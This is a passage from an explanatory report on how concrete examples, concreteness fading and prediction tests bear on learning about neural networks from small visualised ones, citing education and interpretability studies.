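With the new materials, the abstract group's large advantage disappeared. The remaining difference of 5 percentage points on the abstract task could easily be due to chance (p = 0.835). Trninic and colleagues suspect that the empty cup made the biggest difference, but they changed the cups and the stories together, so they can't be sure. They also kept students who had scored below chance on the lesson, whom the earlier studies had excluded, but this didn't explain the new result.

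These experiments are only loosely comparable to learning about large networks from small ones. The new tasks followed exactly the same rules as the lesson, and the researchers told the students so, which meant that applying those rules was always right. A large network shares only some properties with a small one, so a learner also has to know which findings don't carry over.

Another of Trninic and colleagues' tasks comes closer. Students answered 11 questions about a five-element system that keeps only some of the old rules. Every element still has another that cancels it, for example, but 1 + 2 is now 3 instead of 0. The concrete group scored 78% and the abstract group 70%, a difference that became significant only after the researchers removed six students with extreme scores. All the students had already practised on the other two tasks, so these scores don't reflect the lesson alone.

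As the full cup suggests, a correct example can still encourage the wrong expectation. A tanh layer with two neurons usually stretches the grid without merging any points, so a student who sees only tanh pictures might conclude that no layer merges points. Adding a ReLU picture would show that whether a layer merges points depends on the activation function.

### Moving from a concrete case to a general rule

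Teachers can combine concrete and abstract examples through concreteness fading. They start with a concrete case and gradually remove its details until only the general rule is left.

McNeil and Fyfe (2012), in *“Concreteness fading” promotes transfer of mathematical knowledge*, tested this with the same three-element system. They analysed results from 73 undergraduates in three groups:

- The abstract group learned only from arbitrary symbols.
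- The concrete group learned from measuring cups, then pizza slices, then tennis balls.
- The fading group started with measuring cups, replaced them with the Roman numerals I, II and III, and finally replaced the numerals with arbitrary symbols.

Each group answered 24 practice questions. They then took a 24-question test on a new version of the system immediately, one week later and three weeks later. The fading group averaged 22.85 correct answers across the three tests, compared with 20.03 for the other two groups combined. On the first test, the abstract group averaged 21.04 and the concrete group 16.65. After three weeks the gap was smaller, with averages of 21.04 and 19.82.

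The shrinking gap could mean that knowledge from concrete examples becomes more general with time, as McNeil and Fyfe suggest. The concrete group may also have benefited from practice on the earlier tests, since it had the most room to improve. The fading group may have succeeded partly because it saw three very different versions of the system, rather than because of their order. The cups, pizza and tennis balls all involved leftovers, so they may have been too alike to reveal the general rule.

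Other evidence supports fading. *Concreteness fading in mathematic and science instruction* (Fyfe, McNeil and colleagues, 2014) reviews the research and recommends fading. Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning* describes a later experiment in which children taught with fading did well on both the early problems and the transfer test. Children who saw only concrete materials had the lowest transfer scores. These studies concern mathematics and science lessons. *One Instructional Sequence Fits all?* (2021) examines whether the same sequence suits mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

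A lesson on decision boundaries that moves from concrete to abstract could start with a drawing of the XOR network's bent line and the straight cut across it. It could then drop the drawing and keep a table of inputs and hidden representations. Finally, it could state the general rule that the decision boundary is the set of inputs that the network maps onto the flat boundary in the last hidden layer. Students could then apply the rule to a layer with 512 neurons, which they can't draw.

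The last step matters because if a lesson moves from concrete examples to a false general rule, such as "layers never merge points", students would learn to apply the mistake more widely.

### Feeling sure without understanding

A picture can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips, and then to explain step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The experiment shows that people can overrate their own understanding, but it doesn't show that pictures cause this, because the participants hadn't had a lesson.

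Kaur and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem among data scientists using interpretability tools, which produce charts meant to explain a model's predictions. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This study is closer to this report's subject because the charts describe machine-learning models, but they show how much each input contributes to a prediction rather than how a layer transforms its input space.

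*Qualitative evaluation of visualizations for list based iteration* found the same gap between ratings and understanding among programming students. The students used visualisations to learn how a program works through the items in a list. They called the visualisations clear and helpful, but showed flawed understanding when they faced a new problem. An earlier study of the same visualisations found that students improved while using them, but that the improvement didn't last.

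*Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a meta-analysis of 50 studies, found that interesting but irrelevant details slightly reduced learning (g = −0.16). The effect was strongest for comprehension and weakest for transfer. In an animation of a layer, the direction the plane rotates between two frames could be such a detail, because it doesn't affect the output.

High ratings for a tool such as NeuroViz are therefore weak evidence that its users can predict what a network will do.

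### Three predictions to carry over

Suppose that someone has studied the XOR network, several warped grids and the repeated tents. They might try to answer these questions about larger networks:

| Question | Answer suggested by the pictures | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| If we remove every activation function from a large fully connected network, what shape is the boundary between two classes? | Flat | Flat |
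| If a token enters an attention layer with the same vector in two different passages, does it always leave with the same vector? | Yes, because a layer sends each point to one fixed place | No, because the result also depends on the other tokens |
| How many regions does a trained digit classifier with three layers of 64 neurons have on a flat slice? | Billions, because each layer folds the space again | Tens of thousands |

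The first prediction is sound because it follows from multiplying out the layers, which works at any width and depth. But the learner needs to remember this reason as well as the picture. Attention in a transformer is itself nonlinear, so removing the activation functions wouldn't make the whole model affine.

The second prediction fails because the small networks contain no attention, so a learner can't tell from their warped grids that another kind of layer might behave differently.

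The third fails because a learner could easily mistake what depth can do, which the tents show correctly, for what training usually does. With hand-chosen weights, three layers of 64 neurons can make at least 2.2 billion regions on a plane, but the trained digit classifier that Hanin and Rolnick measured had only tens of thousands.

### Testing understanding by asking for predictions

Researchers have already used prediction tests to study another kind of picture, the feature visualisation, which a computer generates to show what a particular neuron responds to. For example, the image for a neuron that responds to dogs' ears might be full of ear-like shapes.

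Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that people who understand what activates a neuron should be able to predict what happens when part of a photograph is hidden. Their test works as follows:

1. Show the participant nine reference images for one unit, a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of a photograph.
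2. Show two copies of a new photograph, with a square covering a different part of each.
3. Ask which copy activates the unit more strongly, and how confident the participant is on a scale from 1 to 3.
4. Compare the answer with the network's actual response.

Participants who saw feature visualisations scored about 67%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A control group with no reference images scored 60%, presumably because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters. The visualisations therefore added only about 7 percentage points. Ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit helped just as much.

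*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) evaluated a new way of making feature visualisations using people's opinions and predictions. In the main study, 58 people rated how well images matched a word or a set of photographs, and described other images in their own words. In a second study, 42 people took a prediction test based on the earlier one. For hidden neurons, they answered correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL's images and 88.9% with those from MACO, an earlier method. For output neurons, the scores were 100% and 92.9%.

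The percentages and the study design imply 126 answers per method for the hidden neurons, where VITAL was ahead by eight, and 42 for the output neurons, where it was ahead by three. Differences this small could plausibly be due to chance. Görgün and colleagues also report no scores for people who saw no visualisations, so we can't tell how much either method helped. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced MACO, included such a group among its 191 participants.

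Feature visualisations show the same network that the questions are about, whereas a test of transfer would have to teach people with one network and question them about another. Researchers could randomly assign beginners to a lesson with warped grids, a text lesson on the same facts, or no lesson. All three groups would then answer questions about a larger network whose behaviour had already been measured. The group without a lesson would show how much people can guess, and confidence ratings would show whether the pictures make people surer of wrong answers. Repeating the test a few weeks later would be worthwhile, since McNeil and Fyfe's groups drew closer together over time.

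The test should include questions that the pictures help with and questions on which they mislead, with a separate score for each kind. Suppose that people without a lesson get 60% of both kinds right, and that the pictures raise the first score to 90% and lower the second to 30%. If there are equal numbers of each kind, the average is 60% with or without the lesson. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the lesson had no effect, although it had taught people both a sound rule and a false one.
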